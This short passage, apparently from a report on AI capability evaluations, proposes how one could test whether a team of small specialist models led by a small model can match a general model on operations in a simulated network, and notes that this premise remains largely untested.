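A direct test of the decomposition argument would put a team of small specialists, led by a small model, through a simulated network that included some steps none of them had practised. It would then compare the team with a general model of similar cost. The evaluations above tested general models on whole operations and specialists on single skills, so the third premise, that something cheap can join the skills, remains largely untested.
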